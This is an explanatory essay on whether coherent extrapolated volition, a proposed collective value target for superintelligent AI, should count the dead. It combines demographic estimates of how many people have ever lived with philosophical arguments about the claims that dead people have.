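# Whether a collective value target for AI should count the dead

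## What a collective value target is and whom it would count

A collective value target is a goal for a very capable AI that the AI works out from the wishes of many people, rather than one its designers wrote down. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) contains the best-known proposal of this kind. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) would act on what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought for longer. Any such target needs a rule for whose wishes count. Yudkowsky's rule counts everyone alive when the system starts. It excludes everyone who has died, a group several times larger, and whether it should is an open question.

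### Why anyone would avoid a written list

Companies steer today's models with documents that their own staff write. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts faithfulness to human intent first among them. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution that, according to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), directly shapes their behaviour. The public has had some say in such documents. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed parts of it where the two differed. A collective value target would make people's values themselves the goal, rather than consult people about a text.

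Among other arguments against giving a superintelligence a written list, which he mocks as "Ten Commandments", Yudkowsky argues that any list leaves things out. If what people care about is, very roughly, a sum of components, $U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + U_3(x) + \dots$, with one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, then ten commandments might carry over rough copies of the first ten. Even those copies would be wrong in places, and the AI would give no weight to $U_{11}$ and everything after it. For instance, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

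A list also freezes its authors' mistakes. The example in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that restates the proposal, is a superintelligence built by the ancient Greeks. Had they programmed in their own values directly, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with that. People now may be just as wrong about something. (The Greeks in this example serve as a warning. They are also among the dead whose inclusion is in dispute.)

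Fairness is another reason to consult everyone. The programmers of the first superintelligence would have no special claim to decide for everybody else. Yudkowsky also wants to give rival groups as little reason as possible to fight over what the machine will do, and a procedure that consults everyone is easier to agree on in advance than anyone's favourite list of principles.

### Fred and the two boxes

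What people ask for is a poor guide to what they want, as Yudkowsky illustrates with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in either box A or box B. He guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

Extrapolation is the step from Fred's decision to his volition. The AI takes a model of Fred's mind, changes something about it, and predicts what the changed Fred would choose. In the box example, the AI changes only a single fact, so the step is easy to miss.

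It can be much longer. Yudkowsky next imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligence to be. Fred has never heard of a superintelligence. He would need years of teaching, and he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Small accidents along the way could produce different later Freds, who would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Some of his current wishes still carry over. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he knows nothing of either.

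Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. Fred in the box example scores low on all three, but most people who have ever died seem more like the hunter-gatherer.

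### The four clauses of the formula

CEV applies this to everybody at once. Four clauses of Yudkowsky's formula describe how each person's wishes should change before the AI compares them.

"Knew more" means adding true beliefs and removing false ones, as with the diamond. For a farmer who died in 1300, the missing facts would include most of what people now know about disease, astronomy and the peoples of other continents.

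"Thought faster" means reasoning better from the same starting point. For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky uses the phrase for thinking more cleverly as well as more quickly. But a smarter imagined self is also more distant, because the real person may understand less of its conclusions.

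The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the hatred is reduced in a model of Fred, the resulting Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The clause applies the person's own standard, so a warrior who wished he were more ruthless would presumably be modelled as more ruthless, unless the other clauses changed his mind about ruthlessness.

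The clause "had grown up farther together" is there because people form their values in company. Yudkowsky does not want to know what someone would conclude alone in a padded cell, so the AI must also model how people would argue with and influence one another. This clause is the least settled of the four. The forum post *CEV* objects that it hides a difficulty, since agreement gets harder to reach the further each person's extrapolation runs. The Arbital entry lists only three directions of change (more knowledge, more arguments considered, more self-knowledge and self-control) and has no separate clause about growing up together. The clause also raises an odd problem for the dead. A Sumerian potter could grow up further among other Sumerians or among everyone who has ever lived, and there is no reason to expect both to produce the same person.

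Once the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes, it looks for *coherence*, meaning wishes that many people hold firmly and few oppose. This differs from a majority vote. For example, if nearly everyone objected to being turned into paperclips but people disagreed about the best pizza topping, the AI would act on the shared objection and would not intervene over toppings.

### A first procedure, for an AI that already works

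Yudkowsky intends CEV only as an "initial dynamic", a procedure good enough to find out what procedure humanity would prefer. Humanity might prefer a better way of extrapolating people, a constitution, or no such machine at all, in which case the system should shut itself down in an orderly way. He came to this view while writing the essay, and says in it that the essay is already obsolete.

Membership can also change. In Yudkowsky's example, the process begins with the human beings who exist today, and they decide, once extrapolated, whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. The living could include the dead in the same way. Under this *indirect inclusion*, the dead count only as far as the living, on reflection, want them to.

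The proposal also assumes that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal its builders intend, has been solved. In 2004 Yudkowsky rated choosing "something nice" for the AI to do as a problem of middling difficulty, and thought it harder to build any stable goal that would not wipe out the species. The Arbital entry restricts CEV to builders who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence on a very complicated target. It recommends that the first AI carry out some limited task, with CEV perhaps as the goal of the second. Yudkowsky thought the whole subject a dangerous distraction from the technical work, and on his mailing list he charged $10 for 48 hours' permission to argue about what CEV would decide. He did not charge for pointing out problems with the design, and whom to count is a design question.

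Doubts about the idea remain even if alignment is solved. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it is vague about implementation and that present people might find the extrapolated values alien. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but he was uneasy because something in any much better future will horrify people now, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. He asked, "Should the past have a veto over the future?" "The past" here means the present generation, but the question applies at least as well to people who are already dead.

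### The extrapolation base

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. It consists of the "billions now in existence" in Yudkowsky's essay and "currently existing humans" in the Arbital entry.

Humanity's extrapolated volition can't decide whom to count in the first round, because the AI needs a set of minds to extrapolate before it can compute that volition. Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem with a nonsense word, saying that you cannot ask which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. Somebody has to supply a starting definition, but you can then see what it recommends and repeat the process until the answer stops changing.

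The choice of who is counted first may also affect who is counted in the end. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable first procedures might settle into different final ones, each best by its own standards. As a toy case, suppose there are ten dead people for every living one and a bare majority of the current base chooses the next base. If the first base is the living, they alone decide whether to include the dead, but if it is everyone who ever lived, the dead can't be removed unless some of them vote for it. This exaggerates the effect, since CEV does not use bare majorities, but the first base would still have some influence over the second under a softer rule.

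How much it matters whom the target includes depends on *convergence*, meaning whether people who start with different values end up with the same ones after extrapolation. One commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that extrapolating the commenter's brain alone would give the same final answers as extrapolating a much wider group. If that is right, including the dead would not change the result. If it is wrong, the choice of whom to include is one of the most consequential in the design.

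A comment below the Arbital entry imagines several people who each argue for a different base. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants it for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weight by present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, argues for future generations. Dennis, "who is old-fashioned", proposes equal weight for all humans who have ever lived. The commenter doubts that any of these is the obvious one to settle on.

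### The problem of the dead

Dennis's proposal is harder to handle than its place in a comic list suggests. By the usual estimates, seven to fourteen people have died for each person now alive. Most were premodern, which here means born before 1750, a cut-off that suits the available population tables. CEV starts from a reading of each person's brain, or at least an approximate model of their mind. An advanced AI might get one for a living person, but for nearly everyone who has died, there is no brain left to read and no writing of theirs to build a model from.

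Four answers are on offer:

- *Equal share.* Every human being who has ever lived goes into the base with the same weight.
- *Living only.* The base is everyone alive when the target is fixed, and the dead come in by indirect inclusion or not at all.
- *No authority for the dead.* People who are no longer alive have no right to govern those who are, so they stay out on principle, even if an AI could recover their wishes perfectly.
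- *Limited share.* The dead get some weight of their own, but less than their numbers would give them.

The living-only view and the view that the dead have no authority would both count only living people at first. Yudkowsky, who holds the living-only view, treats that limit as a simple starting point that the living may change, while someone who holds the no-authority view thinks the limit is correct. The limited-share view resembles a position from outside the debate about AI. *What we owe the past*, a forum essay, argues for basing ethical decisions partly on the views that past people held.

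The four camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether the dead have *posthumous interests*, meaning interests that anyone can still serve. If they don't, it would be hard to argue that they are owed an equal share, though their views might still be useful as evidence about what is good. The second is whether premodern values would survive reflection. If extrapolation gave the Greek who longs for a glorious death roughly modern values, there would be much less to fear from including him, but also much less reason to do so. The third is whether anyone can know what the dead wanted. An AI that had to infer the values of billions of unrecorded people from a few graves and temple accounts might mostly be counting its own guesses. The fourth is whether numbers would decide the outcome. About nine in ten of the people who ever lived are dead, so including everyone could lead to *numerical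 dominance*, in which the dead settle the result because there are more of them. Whether that happens depends on how the AI combines people's volitions.

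## How many people have died and what share of a count they would hold

The usual estimate of how many people have ever been born is 117 billion, from the Population Reference Bureau's article *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (last updated in 2022). About 8 billion people were alive that year, so about 109 billion had died, or 13.7 for every living person. A recalculation from January 2026 gives about half that ratio. Both totals are rough because nobody counted births for most of human history, and they differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how long premodern people lived.

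### How demographers reach a total

Demographers divide history into periods. For each period they multiply the average number of people alive by the yearly birth rate and the number of years, and then they add up the results:

$$\text{people ever born} = \sum_i \bar{N}_i \times b_i \times t_i$$

In this formula, $\bar{N}_i$ is the average population in period $i$, $b_i$ is the number of births per person per year, and $t_i$ is the length of the period in years.

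The period from 8000 BCE to 1 CE adds more births to the Bureau's total than any other. The Bureau estimates that the population grew from 5 million to 300 million over those 8,000 years. If it grew by the same percentage every year, it averaged only about 72 million, because it stayed small for most of that time. The Bureau assumes 80 births a year for every 1,000 people, which gives about 46 billion births (72 million × 0.08 × 8,000).

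Adding up all the periods, from an imaginary first couple in 190,000 BCE, gives this:

| Period | Births per 1,000 people a year | Births (billions) | Running total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 CE | 80 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 1–1650 | 60 | 39.4 | 94.4 |
| 1650–1750 | 50 | 3.2 | 97.6 |
| 1750–1950 | 31–40 | 10.3 | 107.9 |
| 1950–2022 | 17–22 | 9.1 | 117.0 |

On these figures, half of the dead were born before 1 CE.

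The total depends heavily on the assumption of steady growth. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calculates it in two ways from an older set of the Bureau's figures. Fitting a steady growth curve to each period gives 93 billion people. A shortcut devised by some German school pupils, which uses the midpoint between the starting and ending populations, gives more than 140 billion. Between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, that midpoint is about 152 million, twice the average under steady growth. Real populations presumably followed neither pattern. The Bureau thinks its own method may undercount, because a population that fluctuated could have had a higher average than one that grew steadily.

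### Why the newer total is so much lower

The recalculation is *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), from Random Lives, a website that samples lives from all of human history. It puts the total at 66 billion, with a range of 54 to 83 billion. Since 8.3 billion people are now alive, about 57 billion have died, or 6.9 for every living person. Across the range, the ratio runs from 5.5 to 9.

The gap between the two totals comes from a simple link between births and deaths. Premodern populations barely grew, so about as many people were born each year as died. If people live 25 years on average, about one in 25 dies each year, and the birth rate has to be about one in 25 as well, or 40 per 1,000. In general, the birth rate in such a population is 1 divided by life expectancy at birth. Shorter lives therefore mean more births for the same number of people alive. (Life expectancy at birth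 is an average that includes infants, so a figure of 25 doesn't mean that adults usually died at 25.)

The Bureau believes life expectancy was about 10 years for most of human history, so it uses a birth rate of 80 per 1,000. It mentions an estimate of 10 to 12 years for Iron Age France. Random Lives assumes a life expectancy of 24 years for farming populations (with a range of 20 to 29), or 42 births per 1,000, and 30 years for hunter-gatherers, or 33 births per 1,000.

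If you keep the Bureau's populations but use 42 births per 1,000 for every period before 1750, the total falls from 117 billion to about 79 billion, which closes three quarters of the gap. Most of the rest comes from smaller ancient populations. Random Lives estimates that 232 million people were alive in 1 CE, while the Bureau estimates 300 million.

### What the evidence on premodern lives supports

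The evidence on life expectancy favours the lower total. Roman Egypt probably has the best demographic record of the ancient world, because its census reports survive. *Youth in the study of comparative physiology* (Hill, Sleboda and Millar, 2020) puts life expectancy there at 22 to 25 years. Historians generally use a figure of about 25 to model the wider Roman population, according to the review *Does the longevity of the Sardinian population date back to Roman times?*. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) reports 21 to 37 years for recent hunter-gatherer groups with little or no modern medicine. Those groups are an imperfect guide to prehistory, but the same study gives wild chimpanzees a life expectancy of 13, so if the Bureau were right, people would on average have died younger than chimpanzees for most of human history.

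A population with very short lives also needs many births to keep from shrinking. Hill and colleagues point out that at a life expectancy of 20, women who have children need to have 6 to 6.5 each on average. At 10 to 12 years, far fewer girls would grow up to become mothers, and those who did would need many more children each. Random Lives found no scholarly source for any stable population with lives that short.

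Some estimates of life expectancy are below 24 years. Hill and colleagues report 17 to 21 years for the Paleolithic and Neolithic, based on what they call more tenuous information. A life expectancy of 17 would mean 59 births per 1,000, which would raise Random Lives' total but is still well below the Bureau's 80.

Most older estimates assume longer lives too. *How many old people have ever lived?* (Sánchez-Romero, Ediev and colleagues, 2017) compares four sets of figures for births up to 1945. Three assume a life expectancy of 20 to 25 years and give totals of 46, 67 and 84 billion births. The fourth, the Bureau's 2011 version, implies a life expectancy of 13 years and gives 100 billion.

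The total could still be above 83 billion. In *Is the fraction of people ever born who are currently alive rising*, Cohen (2014) gives a plausible range of 50 to 150 billion and criticizes all earlier authors for admitting too little uncertainty, given how widely estimates vary. They range from 20 billion, which William Petty calculated in 1682, to more than 5 trillion.

Part of the uncertainty is about who counts as human. The estimate of 84 billion starts about a million years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*, and places 33 billion births before 23,000 BCE. Random Lives starts 200,000 years ago and has only 2.9 billion births before 10,000 BCE. Anthropic's Claude supplied the population figures for that early period, and Random Lives describes them as mostly guesses. Anyone who wanted to include all the dead in a value target would have to decide whether to include *Homo erectus*, and by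 some estimates that decision affects more people than are alive today.

### How many of the dead are premodern

By the Bureau's table, 97.6 billion people were born before 1750, making up 83% of everyone ever born and 89% of the dead. Random Lives, which has a period ending at 1800 instead of 1750, estimates that 47.5 billion people had been born by then. Subtracting births between 1750 and 1800 leaves roughly 46 billion people, about 70% of everyone ever born and 80% of the dead on its figures.

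According to Random Lives, Paleolithic hunter-gatherers account for about 95% of human history by time but only 5% of people, and the median human was born around 1121. A dead person is therefore much more likely to have been a medieval peasant than a Paleolithic hunter-gatherer. So the question of whether premodern values would survive reflection is mostly about the values of farming societies.

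### Counting years of life

If every human being had an equal share, a baby who lived for one day would count as much as a woman who died at 80. Someone who dislikes that could weight people by the length of their lives instead, on the grounds that a longer life contains more experience. This would give the living a larger share of the count, because they live much longer than their ancestors did.

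In *The scope of human experience*, a supplement to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Fabiano and Clare multiply the births in each of the Bureau's periods by an estimate of life expectancy at the time. They get 3.7 trillion years of life, of which people now alive account for about 15%. They use everyone born since 1950 as a stand-in for the living and include the years those people can still expect to live.

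Fabiano and Clare's total is probably too high. For 8000 BCE to 1 CE, they multiply the Bureau's 46 billion births by 26 years each and get 1.2 trillion years of life. But an average population of 72 million over 8,000 years gives only 576 billion. The Bureau's birth count depends on its assumption of very short lives, so lengthening the lives means lowering the number of births. Fabiano and Clare also calculate the total using the Bureau's short lives and get 2.5 trillion years, with 22% belonging to the living. They consider those lifespans implausibly low, and they are right, but this version is safer for counting years because, if the Bureau assumed too many births and too few years per birth, the two errors roughly cancel out.

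Adding up the world's population year by year avoids the problem, because it requires no assumption about life expectancy. A 2018 post on Eukaryote Writes Blog does this from 50,000 BCE onwards and finds 1.65 trillion years lived so far, 15% of them by people now alive. This total leaves out the years that people now alive have yet to live, so their share would be higher under Fabiano and Clare's method.

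### Counting only people who grew up

Another option is to count only people who lived long enough to form adult values. This would exclude many of the dead, because childhood was so dangerous before modern medicine. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, gathered mortality rates from 20 hunter-gatherer and 43 historical populations. About 27% of infants died in their first year and about 47.5% died before adulthood. Both figures may be too low. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) explains that people often kept no record of infant deaths, and that small skeletons decay faster than large ones.

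According to Our World in Data, half of all children died before the age of about 15. People sometimes put the age at five, as Random Lives does while citing the same source. The lower age may be right for some places. In Roman Egypt, according to Hill and colleagues, half of all girls had died by about five and half of all boys by about ten.

Our World in Data calculates that more than 50 billion of the people born before 1850 died as children, by applying a child mortality rate of one half to the Bureau's figures. These children had wants, but they never held a considered view about honour, God or how to govern a village. It is unclear how an AI could know enough to extrapolate the values of someone who died at three weeks. But if the base leaves these children out because they had no adult values, it should also leave out living children, and Yudkowsky's rule does not exclude them.

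Sánchez-Romero and colleagues reconstructed the world's population by age, which makes it possible to compare living adults with everyone who ever reached adulthood. They used two sets of historical figures, one with 113 billion births up to 2010 and the other with 77 billion. The number of people who ever reached 18 is almost the same in both, at 44.7 and 45.8 billion. The set with more births also has more child deaths, so many of the extra people never grew up. About 4.7 billion people aged 18 or over were alive in 2010, just over 10% of all who had ever reached that age in either set.

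Agreement between two reconstructions doesn't prove that 45 billion is right, and Random Lives' figures suggest fewer. Halving its 47.5 billion births before 1800 leaves about 24 billion people who grew up. That is still almost three times the world population in July 2026, which the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) put at 8.2 billion, children included.

Raising the age further doesn't increase the living's share of the count. The journalist Fred Pearce once suggested that half of all people who had ever reached 65 might be alive today. Sánchez-Romero and colleagues tested this and found that the share in 2010 was between 5.5% and 9.5%. Only 524 million people were over 65 that year, because most people in the large modern generations were still younger. On their figures, the living make up no more than about 15% of the people who ever reached any given age.

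### The ratios side by side

| What is counted | Total | Share held by the living | Dead for each living unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People born (Population Reference Bureau, 2022) | 117 billion | 7% | 13.7 |
| People born (Random Lives, 2026) | 66 billion | 13% | 6.9 |
| People who reached 18 (Sánchez-Romero and colleagues, 2010) | 45–46 billion | 10% | 8.5–8.8 |
| People who reached 65 (Sánchez-Romero and colleagues, 2010) | 5.5–9.5 billion | 5.5–9.5% | 9.5–17 |
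| Years of life, including expected years (Fabiano and Clare) | 2.5–3.7 trillion | 15–22% | 3.5–5.6 |
| Years already lived (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2018) | 1.65 trillion | 15% | 5.7 |

The ratio is uncertain by a factor of two because of births alone, and the choice of unit adds more uncertainty. But the dead hold at least 78% of the total in every row of the table. If each person had one equal share, the dead would hold between 87% and 93%.

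The dead would outnumber the living even if the count left out everyone born before 1800, so their majority doesn't depend on guesses about prehistory. Birth records are reasonably good from 1800 onwards, and Random Lives adds up 18.3 billion births since then. About 10 billion of those people have died, and 8.3 billion are alive.

Waiting would not increase the living's share of the count by much. Their share of everyone ever born is rising now because the number of people alive is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the number ever born. Cohen shows that this share must start to fall if the population levels off or declines. The Census Bureau expects the population to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, and Sánchez-Romero and colleagues expect the share to peak at between 8% and 12% in the second half of this century.

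## The case for giving the dead an equal share

Counting every human being once would give the dead about nine tenths of the extrapolation base. Most of the arguments for doing so come from political philosophy, where they concern elections, wills and human extinction, so they need some adjusting before they apply to a value target. Several of them show only that the dead deserve some consideration, not that a medieval weaver should count for as much as someone alive today.

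### The date of death as an arbitrary line

In January 2013, someone in an online discussion of CEV asked why the AI should extrapolate the wishes of only the people who exist now: "Why present and not also future (or past!)?" The questioner was asking why past and future people should count only through present people's wishes, not whether present people should care about them.

The living are included because they are human beings with values of their own, and the same was true of everyone who has died. Excluding a group would require some difference that bears on whose wishes should count. No such difference separates people born in Peru from everyone else, so it would be a mistake to exclude them. Excluding the dead is the same kind of mistake, unless the date of someone's death is a relevant difference.

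Suppose twin sisters agree about everything. One has a fatal stroke the evening before the AI fixes its target, and the other dies a week later. Neither lives to see the results, but Yudkowsky's rule lets the second sister's values help shape the future for as long as the AI runs and ignores the first sister's.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on a model of a better-informed version of each person. That version has never existed, so nobody can ask it what it wants, whether the person is alive or dead. Being unable to ask the dead is therefore no reason to exclude them. Building the model may be much harder for a dead person, but that is a practical reason for leaving people out, not a reason of principle.

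The twins example proves less than it seems to, though, because any cut-off produces near misses. A voting age of 18 excludes someone who turns 18 the day after the election, but it isn't arbitrary, because age is a rough sign of maturity. Someone who wants to count only the living therefore has to say what being alive is a sign of, and the best candidate is having a stake in the outcome. Most living people will have to live in whatever world the AI produces, while the dead won't. Being born in Peru doesn't affect whether someone has a stake.

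This objection is good, but it is awkward for anyone who holds the living-only view, because people born after the launch will have the largest stake of all and Yudkowsky's rule leaves them out of the first round too. It also shifts the dispute to whether the AI's decisions can affect the dead.

### Being affected by the decision

Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a democratic decision the *boundary problem*. A popular answer is the *all-affected principle*, on which everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in making it. Theorists had mostly discussed what this means for future people until Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All-Affected Principle*, applied it to the dead. His argument goes roughly like this:

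1. If the all-affected principle is correct, and events after people's deaths can harm them or affect them legally, then democracies should include dead people in their decisions.
2. The all-affected principle is correct.
3. Events after people's deaths can harm them or affect them legally.
4. So democracies should include dead people in their decisions.

Philosophers disagree about the part of the third premise that concerns harm. Bengtson thinks most of them accept it, while Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people who hear the question of whether the dead can be harmed say no. The legal part doesn't depend on that dispute. Bengtson's dissertation, *Who Should Decide?* (2020), gives the example of Steve Jobs, who received 141 patents after his death. A patent gives its holder the power to create legal relationships, so Bengtson concludes that these patents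 affected Jobs and that he would have a claim to take part in decisions about patent law.

The legal argument covers few of the dead, because it needs an institution, such as a patent office, that still recognises the dead person. For nearly all of the dead, no such institution exists, so the argument has to rely on harm.

Bengtson also explains how a democracy could include the dead. He thinks they are in one way easier to include than future people, because they had a chance to say what they wanted. People could state in their wills how they would vote in coming elections and which issues they cared about most, and a trustee could then vote on their behalf. Alternatively, a third of legislators could have the right to delay a bill that conflicts with the interests of the dead, or to demand a referendum on it. The first proposal does nothing for people who died without leaving instructions.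 An AI able to reconstruct their values could do more for them than any trustee.

Bengtson shows where the principle leads but doesn't endorse it. In the same dissertation, he describes work with the political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen arguing that the principle has no good foundation. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a later chapter with the same title as the dissertation, finds that neither this principle nor its main rival, which gives a say to everyone subjected to a decision, works in every case. The principle is weakest where it moves from the claim that someone is affected by a decision to the claim that they should have a say in it.

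One reason people give for that step is that having a say makes people self-governing. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen cite the objection that when a democracy takes over some area of life, each voter gains a tiny share of control over many other people's lives and loses a large share of control over their own. The self-government argument is even weaker for the dead, because they no longer have lives to govern.

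The other main reason for giving people a say is that it lets them protect their interests. This reason fits the dead better, but their interests can be protected without a vote. An executor can get a dead woman's manuscript published, and a court can stop builders from digging up her grave. Neither needs to know her political views. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account*, make a similar point about animals. Voters ought to take animals' interests into account, but it doesn't follow that animals should vote. They think the same may be true of the dead.

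This objection seems weaker against CEV than against elections, since nobody in the extrapolation base casts a vote and the AI acts much as a good trustee would. But including someone in the base does more than protect their interests, because it gives their values some weight in everything the AI does. A dead farmer may have an interest in what happens to his grave or his good name, but it is harder to say which of his interests is at stake when the AI decides whether people in 2300 may divorce. Even if he cared a great deal about divorce, his claim depends on whether caring about something is enough to give him an interest in it after his death. If it isn't, the AI could protect a few interests of the dead without extrapolating their views on every subject.

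Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen treat it as a considered moral judgement that the dead should not take part in democratic decisions. They point out that most people don't call a decision undemocratic because no dead people took part. This common view can't settle much here, since the dispute is about whether to include the dead.

Their article also contains an example that a defender of the dead could use. They consider the view that democracy is valuable because it is part of how people relate as equals. This view applies only to people who are socially related, so they consider whether the living and the dead are. In their example, a man's parents die in a car crash, and each leaves a book manuscript and a will asking for it to be published. He publishes his father's book but not his mother's, because he believes that women shouldn't write books. He seems to be treating his dead mother as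 an inferior. If being able to treat someone this way is enough to make two people socially related, then the living and the dead are related, and the dead should have a say.

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen conclude that anyone who values democracy for this reason has to reject that account of social relations. They admit that the theory then can't explain what is wrong with the son's behaviour. A defender of the equal share could keep the account and accept the result. But a simpler explanation is that the son should have treated his two parents alike, which he could do without giving either of them a share in running the country.

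Even if the all-affected principle is correct, it probably supports at most a limited share for the dead, rather than an equal one. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, uses the principle to argue that younger people should have more voting power, because a decision may affect some people more than others. By the same reasoning, someone whose only stake is posthumous should get less weight than someone who will live under the AI for 50 years.

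### Neutrality about what happens after death

Liberal political philosophers usually want the state to stay neutral on controversial religious and metaphysical questions. One of those questions is whether the dead still exist and care about what happens in this world, and giving votes only to the living looks like taking a side. In *La démocratie post mortem*, Mulgan (2003) argues that liberals who prefer ordinary elections have to explain how that preference is neutral.

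Mulgan describes a practical scheme for voting after death, so impracticality alone doesn't justify excluding the dead. Every adult would receive ten votes for life and choose when to use them. People who died with votes left could pass them to a proxy, with binding instructions that might include how to consult them after death. The scheme is equal in that everyone gets ten votes and the dead can use only what they saved. It gives no votes to anyone who died before it started, so a value target that included the dead of 1300 would need some other rule.

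There may be no neutral option, which weakens the argument. A rule that counts the dead because they might still have a stake favours people who believe in an afterlife, just as excluding the dead favours people who don't. Neutrality also matters less for CEV than for a government. Governments stay neutral partly because they can't settle who is right, whereas the first clause of Yudkowsky's formula has the AI replace false beliefs with true ones. If the dead survive somewhere, the extrapolated living would know it and could decide what to do.

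### What the living owe for past sacrifices

Another argument starts from what the living owe the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue that it would be wrong for humanity to choose extinction, even if everyone alive agreed and nobody was born later to object. The choice would wrong earlier people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

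In Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, Jeff desperately needs a liver transplant. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff wronged Michael, although Michael had no duty to help and Jeff had promised him nothing. Kaczmarek and Beard argue more generally that when someone makes a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require, reasonably expecting it to let another person achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

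Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it isn't clear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that people can betray a trust they never agreed to. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they haven't betrayed you. In their reply, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard say that the neighbours did betray your trust but may have been justified. They add that you trusted the neighbours to respond to moral reasons, not to your "wishes, dreams and hopes".

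That reply preserves the duty but makes it much less useful to someone who wants the dead in the base. It requires an AI not to waste what earlier people gave up for posterity, but it doesn't require the AI to find out what they wanted and do it. A soldier who died in 1944 may have hoped that his country would stay Christian. On this account, his country owes it to him to make good use of the peace, whether or not anyone goes to church. Kaczmarek and Beard also hold that past people can't demand a greater sacrifice than they made, and that obligations to the past should play a decisive role only if they broadly fit living people's long-term interests and their own conception of a good life, which gives the living something close to a veto.

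The duty is also owed to only some of the dead. A baby who died at three weeks made no sacrifice. A slave who spent 30 years building a harbour gave up far more than most volunteers do, but he didn't choose to, so the principle as it stands doesn't cover him.

The philosopher Janna Thompson comes closer to giving the dead a say. In *Obligations of Justice and the Interests of the Dead* (2016), she argues that citizens owe respect to their predecessors' contributions, which includes giving weight to what those predecessors wanted for later generations. She describes this as treating past generations as participants in long-term policy. She doesn't accept that their concerns should be discounted because they can't have experiences or because their interests are hard to find out. Under her view, a value target would include what the dead wanted for posterity, but not necessarily their other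 wishes. But her argument is about members of one political society. Extending it to everyone would require treating humanity as a single society with a shared history of contributions, and it is hard to see a farmer in the Andes in 900 and a programmer in Oslo today as members of the same society.

In *Is it moral to respect the wishes of the dead above the living?*, Lam (2017) argues that people let institutions honour the wishes of the dead in the hope that their own wishes will be honoured later. Lam calls this vanity and narcissism and thinks the living should decide what is best for themselves. But bad motives for honouring a duty don't show that the duty doesn't exist. Lam is also criticising the practice of putting the dead *above* the living, whereas an equal share would weight them equally. The dead so heavily outnumber the living, though, that he might not see much difference.

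### The dead as members of the community

The English writer G. K. Chesterton, in *Orthodoxy* (1908), called tradition "the democracy of the dead". He argued that democrats, who won't disqualify people because of the accident of their birth, shouldn't disqualify them because of the accident of their death either. This resembles the arbitrariness argument, but adds that the dead are still members of the democracy. Chesterton's aim was fairly modest, though. He was defending customs and old stories that generations of ordinary people had kept alive, against the opinions of a few clever contemporaries. In his account, the dead have a say through the traditions they handed down. Living people bring those traditions into the base, so counting only the living would already give him some of what he asked for.

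Many societies have treated the dead as members more literally. Gwern's essay *The Narrowing Circle* collects examples. A Nigerian chief in the early twentieth century said that land belongs to a vast family, of whom many are dead, few are living and countless are not yet born. An account of Chinese kinship compares descent to an endless rope that passes over the present, so that if a man dies without an heir, his ancestors fall away along with his unborn descendants. Across the ancient Mediterranean and Mesopotamia, people fed dead relatives through tubes built into their graves.

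Gwern uses these examples against the popular idea that moral progress means caring about more and more kinds of beings. The circle of concern used to include the dead, but it no longer does. People neglect graves, forget the names of their great-grandparents and sell the family estate if the offer is high enough. Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. If the modern world stopped caring about the dead without a good reason, then the feeling that counting them would be absurd is poor evidence that it would be wrong.

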